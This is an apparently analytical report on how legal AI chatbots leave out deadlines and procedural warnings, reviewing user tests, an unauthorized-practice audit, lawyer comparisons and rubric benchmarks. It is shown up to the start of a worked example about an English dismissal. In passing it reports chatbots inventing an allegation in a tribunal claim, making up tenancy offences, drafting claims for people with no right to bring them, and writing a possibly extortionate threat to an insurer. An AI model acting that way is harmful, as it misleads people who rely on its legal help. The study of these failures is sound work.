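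#### Signs of improvement since 2023

Two law firms tested ChatGPT in 2023, and both found that it did not ask for more information. SG Murphy, a Belfast firm, rated 73% of its answers below the standard of a real lawyer (Law Society of Ireland, *Solicitor firm SG Murphy puts ChatGPT to the test*, 2023). Bird & Co, an English conveyancing firm, found that it often got dates, locations and figures wrong. Bird & Co put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 about two years later and reported real progress and fuller explanations, but still found important gaps (Legal Futures, *Test shows ChatGPT still falling short in key areas, says conveyancer*).

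The most recent comment from practitioners on how AI handles employment deadlines is fairly favourable. *Why AI is not replacing employment lawyers just yet* (2026), a leaflet from the English law firm Lightfoots, accepts that AI will "generally flag up the importance of acting early due to short time limits". The firm is advertising its own services and has no reason to flatter chatbots, so the concession probably reflects what its solicitors see. But this is an impression from daily work, for which the leaflet gives no figures, and a reminder to act early is only a generic warning on its own.

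In the leaflet, Lightfoots is less favourable about drafting. It describes a client dismissed for alleged gross misconduct whose AI-written appeal letter left out some key points. The firm also gave a chatbot the facts of a clear gross misconduct case, with a few complaints about unfairness added, and the chatbot concluded that there was a claim for unfair dismissal. When asked to draft the tribunal claim, it added an allegation nobody had suggested, that colleagues had kept their jobs after the same offence.

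### Missing conditions in consumer answers

Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* describes a broader test that the UK consumer organisation ran in September 2025. Researchers put 40 common questions on money, law, health and consumer rights to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity. They collected 228 answers rather than 240, because an AI Overview appeared for only 28 of the questions. Which?'s experts, including members of its legal helpline, marked the answers. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT second lowest at 64%.

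Two of the legal examples involve omissions. In one, the question was about a user's rights when broadband is slower than promised. Under a voluntary code run by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, customers can leave such a contract without penalty, but only if their provider has signed up to the code. The answers from ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Meta AI all left out that condition. In the AI Overviews and Meta AI answers, the omission became a false statement that users could leave any contract free of charge. A tester who noticed only the false statement would record an error and not count the answer as an omission.

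The other example was about a builder who does a bad job or keeps a deposit. Gemini advised withholding money. Which? recommends against this because it can put the customer in breach of contract and weaken their position later. An answer that tells a Florida tenant to withhold rent without mentioning the seven-day notice has a similar gap, since the user learns about a step but not its risks. Gemini also didn't suggest taking legal advice before going to the small claims court. That suggestion would have been a disclaimer, and omitting it is much less serious than omitting the warning about breach of contract.

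Which?'s scoring doesn't separate general advice to consult a professional from specific warnings about deadlines, jurisdiction or procedure. One of its five criteria, which it calls ethical responsibility, covers whether an answer carries clear warnings, such as advice to consult a professional first, so adding a standard sentence to every answer could raise a chatbot's mark. Which? published an overall score for each tool and described selected failures, but it did not count omissions, and none of its published legal examples concerns tenancy or employment.

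Researchers at Which? removed one source of error by asking every question from a UK location. None of the legal failures they describe comes from a chatbot applying American law.

### How often chatbots advise and how often they refer

The largest and most recent review, *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 models against a rule that most US states apply to people without a law licence. Anyone may explain the law in general terms, but applying it to someone's particular situation without a licence is the unauthorized practice of law.

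The researchers collected 65 cases from 33 state and federal courts in which a judge had ruled on this question. The cases covered immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, family law and foreclosure (a lender's seizure of a mortgaged home). Those categories do not include tenancy or employment, although foreclosure raises some of the same issues as eviction.

The researchers turned each case into a three-turn conversation. In one, a couple have fallen behind on their mortgage, face foreclosure and may try to renegotiate the loan. The first message explains this and asks which documents to file in court, the second asks the chatbot to help write them, and the third asks what other legal authorities to cite. In the real case, a company had drafted a court document for the couple to file themselves. The researchers changed the names, dates and sums of money because some chatbots had recognised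 the cases in early trials.

Seventeen of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Some dated from 2023, which let the researchers see how behaviour had changed. The other six were the free and top paid models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers ran every conversation on every model three times with the user's state included and three times without, which produced 26,910 responses.

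Another language model then labelled each response for whether it gave legal advice and whether it referred the user to a lawyer or a legal aid organisation. On a sample, its labels agreed moderately well with those of two of the researchers.

| Result | All responses | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave legal advice | 58.4% | 20.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 88.5% (DeepSeek R1) |
| Referred the user to a lawyer or legal aid | 81.0% | 38.8% (OpenAI's chat-latest) | 96.0% (Gemma 2 2B) |

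#### What the advice figure measures

Neither column shows whether a response mentioned a deadline. Under the marking guide, telling the couple facing foreclosure about the general process and its timing is legal information, which anyone may give, while naming the documents they should file is advice. A response counts as advice if any part of it is advice, even if it includes a disclaimer. Two answers could therefore get the same label even if only one gave the filing deadline.

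The advice label and an omission test can rate the same response in opposite ways. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, answered a request to draft a document with one sentence saying it could not help. Escher and colleagues count that as perfect compliance, but against a reference list it would have an omission rate of 100%. Conversely, a response that calculated the couple's exact deadline for answering the lender's lawsuit would give them what a competent lawyer would, but it would probably count as unauthorized practice because it applies the law to their facts. A chatbot with a lower advice rate is therefore not necessarily safer for a user with a deadline approaching.

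The advice figure does show how much people could now be relying on these answers. Newer models gave advice significantly more often than older ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, gave more advice than its Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, in 60 of the 65 cases, and its overall rate was 35.6 percentage points higher. Between the two releases, in January 2026, Anthropic revised the document that sets out how its models should behave, dropping the 2023 version's instruction to suggest a lawyer instead of giving specific legal advice. The two models also differ in other ways, so this change may not explain the whole gap.

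#### Referrals after the first turn

A referral is a kind of disclaimer, so it gives the user no reason to hurry. The 81.0% includes weak referrals, such as "you may want to consult with an attorney". The figure is 61.5% for responses that clearly told the user to consult one.

Escher and colleagues report that newer models refer users less often. The evidence for this trend is weaker than for the rise in advice, since a decline at least as strong would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The drop within conversations is much clearer. Referrals fell in 22 of the 23 models between the first and second turns, by a median of 12.6 percentage points, and then stayed about the same in the third.

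The researchers conclude that a chatbot becomes less likely to recommend a lawyer as a conversation goes on, but the decline may have other causes. Users usually ask for something different in the second turn than in the first. In the foreclosure conversation, the user first asks what to file and then asks for a draft, and a model might recommend a lawyer less often when it is drafting, however early the request comes. It might also not repeat a recommendation it has already made. The rate levels off after the second turn, which fits either explanation at least as well as it fits a steady effect of conversation length.

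Whatever the cause, a test that covers only the first answer will miss the drop in referrals. A worker who asks whether her dismissal was lawful and then asks for an appeal letter may act on the letter alone. By then, the chatbot is less likely to refer her to someone who would notice the deadline.

#### What changed when the user gave a location

Half of the conversations included a sentence such as "We live in Ohio". In those conversations, 21 of the 23 models gave legal advice more often, by a median of 4.4 percentage points. Escher and colleagues suggest that models advise people more readily when they disclose more about themselves. A simpler possible explanation is that naming the state lets a model apply that state's rules, when it might otherwise have to stay general.

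For omissions, the location matters more than a 4.4-point change suggests, because deadlines differ so much from state to state. But the study did not check whether the extra advice included the right local deadline, or any deadline at all. Models do respond to a location, then, but it is unclear whether giving one better protects users.

The paper also includes an employment example, outside the main test. It compares how three generations of OpenAI's models answered a question about whether someone who shouts "I resign" during an argument and walks out has really resigned. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, began with a disclaimer and an answer for "most cases". GPT-5.5 Pro, from 2026, began by stating its assumption that the user was in California. This is better than applying American law without saying so, which Ryan and Hardie saw in 2023, because a user in Texas can correct the assumption.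 However, a lawyer would have asked where the user was instead of guessing.

### What four attorneys found in the transcripts

Escher and colleagues also asked four attorneys to read some of the conversations: one specialist in immigration, one in foreclosure and two in personal injury. Each read ten transcripts. The researchers chose ten for each area of law, so the two personal injury attorneys may have read the same ones. The attorneys commented on whether the law was stated correctly and the service met professional standards. Two of the researchers then grouped the comments into themes.

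Lawyers in all three areas complained that the chatbots did not ask for facts they needed. In answers about a car accident, for example, neither Claude Haiku 4.5 nor an older DeepSeek model asked about neurological injuries. One personal injury attorney explained that clients tend to talk about broken bones or whatever seems most serious to them, so a lawyer has to ask about the rest.

A gap of this kind is harder to grade than a missing deadline, because the chatbot never asked about the fact that would have called for a warning, so that fact doesn't appear in the conversation. The same thing can happen in employment disputes. If a chatbot doesn't ask what a sacked English worker had complained about, it can't determine whether the seven-day limit for interim relief applies.

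*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on people who go to court without a lawyer, cites a study in which Yang and colleagues gave language models prompts with necessary information missing. The models filled the gap with an assumption and carried on 41.1% of the time. *PLawBench* (2026) examined 183 low-scoring answers from a simulated legal consultation and reports that the models frequently failed to ask for the evidence needed to back up key facts.

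The foreclosure attorney objected that chatbots answered the user's question as asked. When a homeowner asked how to stop a sheriff's sale (a forced auction of the home), models including Gemini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 suggested steps that would halt it, such as filing for bankruptcy. The attorney would have started with the homeowner's finances, because they determine whether there are alternatives to foreclosure. A delay might also be useful for a reason the homeowner hadn't mentioned, such as having time to sell the house privately for more money. A chatbot could describe bankruptcy accurately and still leave the homeowner unaware of a better option.

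The immigration attorney found that two models gave incomplete lists of the forms someone needs to apply to change their immigration status. The attorney warned that the government might reject such an application as incomplete, or accept it and then refuse it for lack of the required forms and evidence. Of the attorneys' published comments, this is the closest to describing an answer that omits a notice requirement, since in both cases the user takes the right step but not in the way the law requires.

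Some complaints were about bad advice rather than missing advice. One model's draft threatened an insurer with a complaint to the state regulator, which an attorney said might amount to extortion. Another model recommended submitting documents that do not exist. A reviewer called the certainty of Claude Fable 5's step-by-step directions "worrying." The attorneys also saw some good in the transcripts, including lists of resources and encouragement to get help.

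The paper doesn't report any missing filing deadlines among the failures in the transcripts. The chatbots may usually have given the deadlines, or the attorneys may not have looked for them because nobody had asked them to. The paper also doesn't say how many of the 40 transcripts had each fault, so the attorneys' findings can suggest what belongs on a reference list but not how often chatbots leave it out.

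The attorneys may also have judged the chatbots strictly. Before rating each conversation, they read the court case behind it, which described what had gone wrong when someone without a licence gave advice. They also knew that chatbots had written the answers, and they had no lawyer's answer to the same message for comparison.

### Other studies that come close to a count

*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of legal AI systems on Chinese law, has a category for time limits that includes the three-year limitation period and the 15-day period for an appeal. But it instructs its judge model to identify only errors present in the answer, so an answer that never mentioned the appeal period would probably pass.

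Queensland's tenancy regulator, the RTA, asked an AI tool which offences can apply to tenants and found that the tool had made up most of its answer (*Be cautious when using AI to understand tenancy law*, 2025). The problem here was wrong information, which is easier to illustrate than missing information because the regulator could mark the false passages in red.

Stanford Law School researchers show housing experts two AI answers to the same landlord and tenant question and ask them to explain their thinking aloud as they choose the better one. The explanations could reveal a good deal about what the experts find missing. The choices alone can't show how often answers omit something, because experts pick a better answer even when both leave out the deadline for responding to an eviction suit.

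Julie Villalobos, a Californian bankruptcy and personal injury lawyer, makes the most direct claim about deadlines in Bloomberg Government's *AI Legal Misinformation Is Hurting Injury and Bankruptcy Clients* (2025). She writes that AI tools mishandle or overlook details such as limitation periods, and that vague wording about filing deadlines can leave clients with a dangerously incomplete picture. She may be right, but she cites no test, gives no examples of such answers and doesn't say how common they are.

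### What lawyers leave out of their own answers

A chatbot's omissions would be less worrying if lawyers left out just as much when answering the same question. Two studies have tested lawyers and AI systems on the same tasks. In both, the lawyers scored lower on at least some tasks, partly, it seems, because they wrote less.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three specialised legal AI tools and ChatGPT with lawyers from a US firm on 200 legal research questions. Large law firms supplied the questions and the model answers. The lawyers could use any research tool that did not rely on generative AI and, according to Mondaq, spent about 25 minutes on a question. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Overall, the AI products scored between 74% and 78% and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the AI products averaged 80% and the lawyers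 71%, according to Scott's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*.

One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, has authority over nonprofit organisations and trade associations. It generally does not, but there are exceptions, for instance where an association brings its members economic benefits. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored between 80% and 100%. The lawyers lost marks because they concentrated on the basic definition and did not explain the exceptions, and they scored 18%. A trade association relying on the lawyers' answer could have wrongly believed itself exempt, much as a tenant could be misled by a general rule given without its conditions.

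The opposite happened with a question about California's remedies when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised the language of securities trading and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%. Some failed to find the right provisions, and some took the question to be about real estate, in which case extra detail would not help the reader.

Across the study, the lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers were often right but kept their answers short, and so may have left out elements that the model answers contained. Some of the products' zeros will have come from technical failures, since two products returned nothing for a handful of questions.

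The accuracy mark cannot show how much of the lawyers' deficit came from omissions, because it doesn't separate them from mistakes. Markers gave up to three points, and an answer with the right conclusion could drop to two for a small mistake, a small omission or both.

The questions were also easier in one respect than those a member of the public would ask. Each came with an instruction such as "Search California primary law", so the product did not have to work out which jurisdiction's law applied or ask the user. Even so, scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall. On a question about all 50 states, none of the specialised tools mentioned that Colorado had repealed its law, effective 1 July 2025. The lawyers scored only 55% on that question.

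The other comparison is closer to ordinary legal advice. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) used the case of a customer who finds an insect in her drink at a restaurant. Five models and one lawyer with a year's experience each wrote an email advising her. The lawyer had up to six hours. Law students then rated the emails for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness without knowing that a human had written one of them. GPT-4 came first on all three, and the lawyer came last.

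The students still found gaps in the models' emails. Some said that Claude 3's email lacked specific procedural details. ChatGPT 3.5's seemed generic to them. For example, it would leave the customer knowing that she should send a legal notice but not what to put in it. The lawyer's email struck students as empathetic and practical, but it lacked the "exhaustive detail" of the best of the others.

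This study tested one lawyer on one problem, and its design made omissions less likely. The instructions listed the remedies the email should cover, from contacting the restaurant to filing a complaint online. A separate task asked for a summary of the case, including whether the complaint was within the time limit, and a student praised GPT-4 for covering that point well. A customer who did not know that time limits exist would not have asked about them. The students had no reference list, so their ratings for comprehensiveness may partly reflect length. Hemrajani suspects that the long AI summaries made the lawyer's look thin.

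Length and confidence may also affect what people do with an answer. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) compared people's reactions to advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers on traffic, planning and property law. People who did not know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice. The researchers did not assess whether the advice was accurate or complete.

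Neither comparison measured how often the lawyers left out a deadline. Both also prevented the lawyers from asking questions before answering, which is one of a lawyer's main safeguards. That safeguard can fail too, since Jerre Miller, the lawyer in the Togstad case, asked questions and still did not mention the two-year limit. To find out whether chatbots do worse than lawyers, researchers would have to give lawyers the same messages that users send to chatbots, and have them answer some in a single reply and others after asking whatever they liked. The people checking the replies for deadlines should not know which ones came from a lawyer.

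## How existing legal benchmarks score deadlines and procedure

The lawyers who reviewed chatbot answers mostly described gaps without counting them. Several research groups have built tests that could be used to count these gaps, because the tests score each answer against a list of points experts expected it to include.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers, which researchers can run again on each new model. Many older legal benchmarks use multiple-choice questions or short answers with a key. The newer ones accept long answers and mark them with a *rubric*, a set of separately checkable criteria, usually with weights. Legal experts write a rubric for each question, and a *judge model*, a language model used for marking, decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

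*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) has 500 legal tasks in English with 9,092 criteria, and a similar set for finance. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 649 questions on Chinese law with 12,337 criteria. *PLawBench*, also on Chinese law, has 850 questions and about 12,500 criteria. *LexAgentHallu* has 3,414 questions that test legal agents, which are models that search and use other tools over several steps. Its judge model checks answers for 27 types of error instead of awarding points.

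None of the four benchmarks reports a separate score for omitted deadlines. Some lower an answer's score for omitting one, but usually by less than the deadline's importance to the user would suggest.

### What a missing deadline costs

The lawyers who wrote PRBench's legal tasks gave each criterion a weight between -10 and +10. They reserved +8 to +10 for things an answer needs to deal with the question adequately, and used +1 to +3 for optional extras and negative weights for faults. An answer's score is its total points divided by all the positive points available.

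An invented rubric for the Georgia worker, much shorter than a real one, shows how this works:

| Criterion | Weight | Did the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says federal law forbids dismissal because of pregnancy | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that the timing can be evidence of the reason | +7 | Yes |
| Tells her to keep messages and pay records | +5 | Yes |
| Gives the 180-day deadline | +10 | No |
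| Says she must file a charge before she can sue | +8 | No |
| Gives a wrong deadline | -8 | No |

The answer earns 22 of the 40 positive points, or 55%. Adding the correct deadline would raise the score to 80%, and adding a wrong one would lower it to 35%.

This reverses the incentive that a simple fact check creates. A chatbot with a 70% chance of getting the deadline right would raise its expected score from 55% to 66.5% by stating it. Stating the deadline raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 44%.

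If no one had written the last row, answers with a wrong deadline and answers with none would both score 55%, so guessing a deadline could not lower a chatbot's score. Readers also could not tell from the total which error the chatbot had made.

In a real rubric, one missing deadline lowers the score less. The median legal task in PRBench has 17 criteria. If the deadline were worth 10 points and the other 16 criteria averaged 6, an otherwise perfect answer that left it out would still score 91%. The weights reflect how much each item contributes to the answer's quality, and the formula has no rule that fails an answer for omitting a decisive warning.

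Chen and colleagues use the same formula. Their consultation questions have 22 criteria on average, so a single warning is diluted about as much.

It is harder to tell how much a missing deadline lowers the score in *PLawBench*. Most of its questions ask for an analysis of a case, and the reasoning earns 10 points per step. A step can include several requirements, as in a sample question about copyright in an image, where the first step covers four legal tests. If a limitation period were one of four requirements in a step like that, a reduced mark would not show which requirement the answer had missed.

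Some questions also require the steps in a set order, and an answer that takes them out of order gets no marks for them. This makes sense for legal reasoning, because there is no point discussing infringement before establishing that copyright exists. But an answer can clearly state the correct time limit and get the same mark as one that never mentions it, even though the deadline's position in the answer would not matter to a dismissed worker.

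#### When silence counts as an error

Silence about a time limit probably does not count as an error in *LexAgentHallu*. All the examples in its "Period Error" category are misstatements.

Some evidence points the other way. The checklist for each question has a field for "required periods", which would allow a judge model to detect a missing one. A neighbouring category, "Exception Omission", explicitly counts omissions as errors. For example, an answer about liability for breaking a contract can fail because it never mentions the exemption for events outside anyone's control. The category applies only where the missing exception decides the outcome, so it is close to the idea of a decisive warning. The researchers could have written the same rule for deadlines, but the definition of a period error does not include it.

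Omitting a step can also count as an error when the answer recommends going straight to a later one. One of the examples is advice to sue when the law first requires the claimant to ask the administrative authority to reconsider. Telling the Georgia worker to go to court without mentioning the charge would be the same kind of mistake. An answer that said only that her dismissal was unlawful would not count as this error, even though it would tell her just as little about the charge.

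### Vague warnings that earn full marks

Whether a generic warning counts depends on the exact wording of the criterion. In their instructions to the judge model, Chen and colleagues give an example criterion that the answer should remind an employee that ending the contract requires prior notice to the employer, "for example, 30-day written notice". An answer that says notice is usually required can still meet this criterion without mentioning the 30 days.

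The instructions tell the judge model to reject wording that is too general, except where a criterion introduces details with "for example", "such as" or "including". The same vague answer would therefore fail "says that the employee must give 30 days' written notice" but could pass "says that the employee must give notice, for example 30 days in writing". An expert could easily write either version and mean the same thing. In an omission test, a generic warning would count as a full one under the second version.

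Disclaimers can also earn points. One of PRBench's eight categories of legal criteria, "Risk & Ethical Disclosure", covers flagging limitations, including disclaimers where necessary, and staying within the rules on unauthorized practice of law. ("Limitations" seems to mean the limits of the advice, not limitation periods.) xAI's Grok-4 Fast Reasoning led this category by a large margin but was more than 10% behind OpenAI's GPT-5 in "Procedural Correctness", the category that covers deadlines.

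This comparison covers only one pair of models, and both categories include other things, but it suggests that a model can be good at caveats without being good at procedure. The overall score adds the two together, so readers can't tell from the total whether a model earned its points by telling users to see a lawyer or by telling them what to file and when.

### Whether the rubric contains the deadline at all

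An answer that omits a deadline loses no points unless a criterion covers that deadline. Akyürek and colleagues make such a gap less likely than most do, because their definition of Procedural Correctness names deadlines and "jurisdiction-specific rules". But the category is much wider and includes criteria unrelated to time. In a sample task, a lawyer wants the best pretrial strategy for a client in New Hampshire who has been charged with wiretapping after filming a police officer. One Procedural Correctness criterion, worth 9 points, is for arguing that the indictment fails if it does not allege a knowing state of mind.

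The same task refers to time limits under a different category, "Practical Utility". An answer appears to lose points there for mentioning stock defences such as the right to a speedy trial or the statute of limitations, presumably because they do not fit the facts, which an expert could reasonably conclude.

Deadlines may be spread across several categories, which makes omissions harder to find. If a worker asks only whether her dismissal was legal, an expert might put the filing deadline under Procedural Correctness, under Practical Utility as a next step, or under "Supplemental Insight", which covers relevant points beyond the main question. The Procedural Correctness score would then leave out some deadline criteria while including criteria on other matters.

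Some questions also ask for the deadline outright. Akyürek and colleagues give "When is the appeal deadline?" as one example of the kinds of decision their tasks involve. A correct answer shows that the model can state the rule when asked, but not that it would mention the rule to someone who had asked about something else.

The tasks are also a weak test of whether a model notices when a question doesn't give a location, as many users' questions don't. The researchers encouraged the experts to hint at the relevant jurisdiction in their questions, partly to make the marking less subjective. The tasks therefore test whether a model applies the right state's law once it has been told the state.

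A second group of experts reviewed the finished rubrics and agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were justified. Because they judged only the criteria already in the rubrics, the figure is weak evidence about whether the first expert forgot any warnings.

#### Standards for urgent cases and unknown locations

Chen and colleagues had their experts agree on eight general standards before writing any rubrics, which reduced the risk of forgotten warnings. Three of these standards directly concern omissions.

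The standard on emergency procedure covers whether a model can recognise that a user needs to act immediately and tell them how. It divides situations into clear emergencies, possible or conditional emergencies, and non-urgent cases. A Florida tenant who has five days to respond to court papers would presumably face a clear emergency.

The standard on jurisdiction also separates three situations: the user has given the place, the place matters but is unknown, or the place makes no difference. When the place matters but is unknown, a model should not assume a jurisdiction without support. Under the standard on information seeking, the model should recognise when key facts are missing and ask for them.

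Of the four benchmarks, this one comes closest to a systematic way of deciding which warnings belong in a rubric. The experts based general criteria on the eight standards and added others specific to each question. Each criterion also belongs to one of six broader dimensions, such as Legal Accuracy or Completeness, and the paper reports scores by dimension, not by standard. It therefore does not report how often models failed to recognise an emergency, although the data might show this.

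The questions also suit the purpose, because the consultation questions come largely from a pool of more than 50,000 real queries and the models received them without added instructions. Labour, employment and social security account for 92 of the 649 questions, more than any area except criminal law. Tenancy has no separate category. The paper does not report scores by area of law, so it does not show the employment results either.

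#### Time limits as a defence

*PLawBench* notes that an answer may harm a user by being "correct but lacking essential procedural guidance". It cites *Measuring What Matters* (2024), by Margaret Hagan of Stanford's Legal Design Lab, for the wider principle that a test should measure risk in a particular task, not accuracy alone. Hagan's paper developed quality standards for legal answers through research with several groups of stakeholders.

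They also gave limitation periods their own scenario among the case analysis questions because of their importance in practice. No other benchmark here does this. However, the results are split by part of the answer (conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes), not by scenario, so there is no published score for limitation periods.

Time limits also come up when the model has to draft a court document. The framework for a defendant's document includes spotting defences based on "the statute of limitations and exclusion periods", which rewards a model for noticing that the claimant is late. The framework for a claimant's document covers the right court, the right parties and the best cause of action, but does not list whether the claim is in time. Individual rubrics may add it, but the general scheme has no entry for warning a claimant about a deadline, which is the warning the Georgia worker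 would have needed.

Models usually scored lower on claimants' documents than on defendants'. GPT-5, for example, scored 61% on claimants' documents and 76% on defendants', though there were only 40 drafting questions. The researchers attribute the difference to what they call blind compliance, in which a model drafts a claim as instructed for someone who has no right to bring it, or for the wrong court. A chatbot that drafts the Georgia worker's appeal letter without a warning fails in a similar way.

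The 60 consultation questions test whether a model asks about important facts missing from the user's story. The model earns up to 3 points for each useful question, so a correct warning about a deadline would earn nothing by itself. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 80%. This is better than the attorneys' complaints about chatbots not asking questions would suggest, in large part because each model was instructed to act as an interrogator and establish details such as the time, place and parties. Members of the public do not give a chatbot those instructions.

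#### Checklists made from model answers

Of these benchmarks, *LexAgentHallu* depends most directly on what an expert remembered to write. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, turned the correct answer to each question into a checklist, with instructions to add nothing that was not in that answer. Legal experts then reviewed the checklists.

Basing the checklist on the original answer keeps the language model from inventing requirements. But if that answer left out a time limit, the checklist would normally leave it out too. Many of the questions come from existing benchmarks, whose writers aimed to answer an exam or consultation question correctly and may have had no reason to include every warning a client would need.

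### What the published scores show

The best overall score on PRBench's legal tasks was 0.50. On the hard half of the tasks, the best score was 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40 with web search. The hard half consists of the 250 tasks on which the tested models scored worst on average, so the low scores there partly reflect how the tasks were selected. GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro ranked first on both the full set and the hard half. Those models are more than a year old, so the scores should not be taken to describe the chatbots people are using in December 2026.

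A score of 0.50 means that, after deductions, the average answer earned half of the available points. It does not mean that half the expected warnings were missing, because answers also lost points for wrong statements of law, weak reasoning and missing case names. Longer answers did not always score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models wrote nearly twice as much as the best-scoring models but scored lower.

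#### Why category scores can flatter a silent answer

A tester interested in deadlines might use the narrower Procedural Correctness score. Akyürek and colleagues calculate category scores by placing each answer on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest, because some tasks have only negative criteria in a category and the ordinary formula does not work there.

As a side effect, an answer gets credit for errors it did not make. Suppose a task's only two procedural criteria are +10 for giving the right deadline and -8 for giving a wrong one. The possible scores run from -8 to +10, a range of 18 points. An answer that doesn't mention the deadline scores 0, which is 8 points above the minimum, so it receives 44%. Under the ordinary formula it would receive 0%. If a category has only negative criteria, an answer that says nothing at all receives 100%.

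The category scores can still be useful for comparing models, but subtracting a Procedural Correctness score from 100% does not give an omission rate.

#### Completeness scores

The nearest thing to a published measure of omissions is the Completeness score in LexRubric. This dimension covers key facts, legal elements, procedures, risks and exceptions. Five of the 18 models give a fair idea of the results:

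| Model | Completeness | Clarity and structure | Legal accuracy | Consultation questions, overall | Exam questions, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.9% | 92.7% | 68.5% | 72.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 72.0% | 94.6% | 69.5% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 92.4% | 60.6% | 70.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.9% | 86.0% | 37.8% | 57.2% | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1% | 87.5% | 54.2% | 58.2% | 72.9% |

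Kimi K2.6 had the highest completeness score of the 18 models. Every model in the table scored 19 to 33 percentage points higher on clarity than on completeness. A user who judges an answer by its clarity and organisation will therefore get little indication of what is missing.

On questions about Chinese law, GPT-5.2 scored 64% for completeness but only 38% for accuracy, which shows that a model can cover the right subjects and still get them wrong. A tester who counted only its omissions would have missed this larger problem.

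The Completeness score still doesn't measure how often answers omit warnings. In a published example, a user is being sued by a former friend over money the friend had sent, and the Completeness criterion is to name at least three facts that help the defence. An answer can meet that criterion without warning about a deadline or a procedure. Some missing warnings will also lower other scores, because an expert could put a criterion about a limitation period under Legal Accuracy. Only 1,505 of the 12,337 criteria, about one in eight, are in the Completeness dimension.

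#### Consultation and exam questions

Fourteen of the 18 models scored higher on exam questions than on consultation questions. The gap was almost 9 points for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Chen and colleagues suggest that exam questions suit models' legal knowledge and structured reasoning, while a consultation requires them to work out what the user wants and organise a longer and more varied set of facts.

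Question length is unlikely to explain the gap, since by the researchers' count the exam questions are longer on average. The rubrics may explain part of it. Consultation questions have about 22 criteria each, three of them for Completeness. Exam questions have about 10 each, with fewer than one Completeness criterion for every two questions. The experts expected a good answer to a real user to cover more, so a model that deals only with the question as asked will lose more points on consultation questions.

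Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, as did two older legal models with very low scores on both, so the gap is common but not universal. Good results on bar exam questions are weak evidence that a chatbot will give a dismissed worker the warnings she needs.

The choice of questions also affects the averages. Chen and colleagues ran three models of different sizes on each question, repaired rubrics that failed to distinguish between them, and dropped questions that still did not. This helps rank models, but if every model left out the same important warning, the question might not distinguish between them and could have been dropped.

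#### Errors about time limits

In *LexAgentHallu*, the most reliable system made at least one error in 89% of its attempts. This figure covers all 27 types of error, and an attempt with one error counts the same as an attempt with ten. The questions were also unusually difficult. For the multiple-choice part, the researchers kept only questions that six models had each failed all four times they tried.

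Attempts that contained an error about a time limit were 2.82 times as likely as average to contain an error about the route for an appeal or other remedy. The researchers suggest that the two errors have a common cause. Someone who finds a wrong deadline when checking answers by hand could also recheck the advice about where to go next. The result does not show whether the same is true when the deadline is missing.

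### Getting an omission count from the existing data

The questions and rubrics of PRBench, LexRubric and PLawBench are public. A tester could search the criteria for time limits, notices and local rules, put the questions to a current chatbot, and count how many of those criteria its answers fail. Searching the text of the criteria would work better than relying on their categories, because deadlines may fall under several. The tester would then have to read the failures to separate missing warnings from wrong ones, and discard any criterion that a generic warning could satisfy.

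The resulting rate would cover only the warnings those experts chose to include and, for two of the three benchmarks, only Chinese law. It would still be more informative about omissions than the scores published so far.

| Benchmark | Does leaving out a deadline lower the score? | What it can show about omitted warnings | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | Yes, if the rubric has a criterion for it | How models compare on procedure in general, and which individual criteria an answer missed | A separate rate for deadlines; whether the model would notice that the user's location was missing |
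| LexRubric | Yes, if the rubric has a criterion for it, but a vague warning may be enough | How completely models answer real users' questions, including on employment | Scores for emergencies, unknown locations or employment questions |
| *PLawBench* | Sometimes; the deadline may be one part of a larger item | Whether a model spots that an opponent's claim is out of time | A score for limitation periods; whether a model asks questions without being told to |
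| *LexAgentHallu* | Probably not, unless the answer recommends a step that skips a required one | Which other errors tend to accompany a wrong time limit | How often an answer says nothing about a time limit |

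## Building a list of the warnings a competent lawyer would give

Experts wrote the public rubrics to judge the overall quality of an answer, so someone who wants to count missing warnings usually has to build a reference list from scratch. The work goes in this order:

1. Write a question in a lay person's words that does not mention the deadline.
2. Fix the place, the date and any other fact that changes the law.
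3. Have several locally qualified lawyers list the warnings separately.
4. Merge their lists.
5. Check every item against an official source.
6. Decide which warnings are required and give each one a weight.
7. Record when the list expires.

In the worked example, a worker in England asks about unfair dismissal ten weeks after her employer dismissed her. The list of warnings for her question has four entries, though a real list would be longer.

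### Writing the question

The worker writes, "I had a permanent job at a warehouse in Leeds for three years. Ten weeks ago they sacked me on the spot for being too slow. Nobody had ever warned me. Is that unfair dismissal?"

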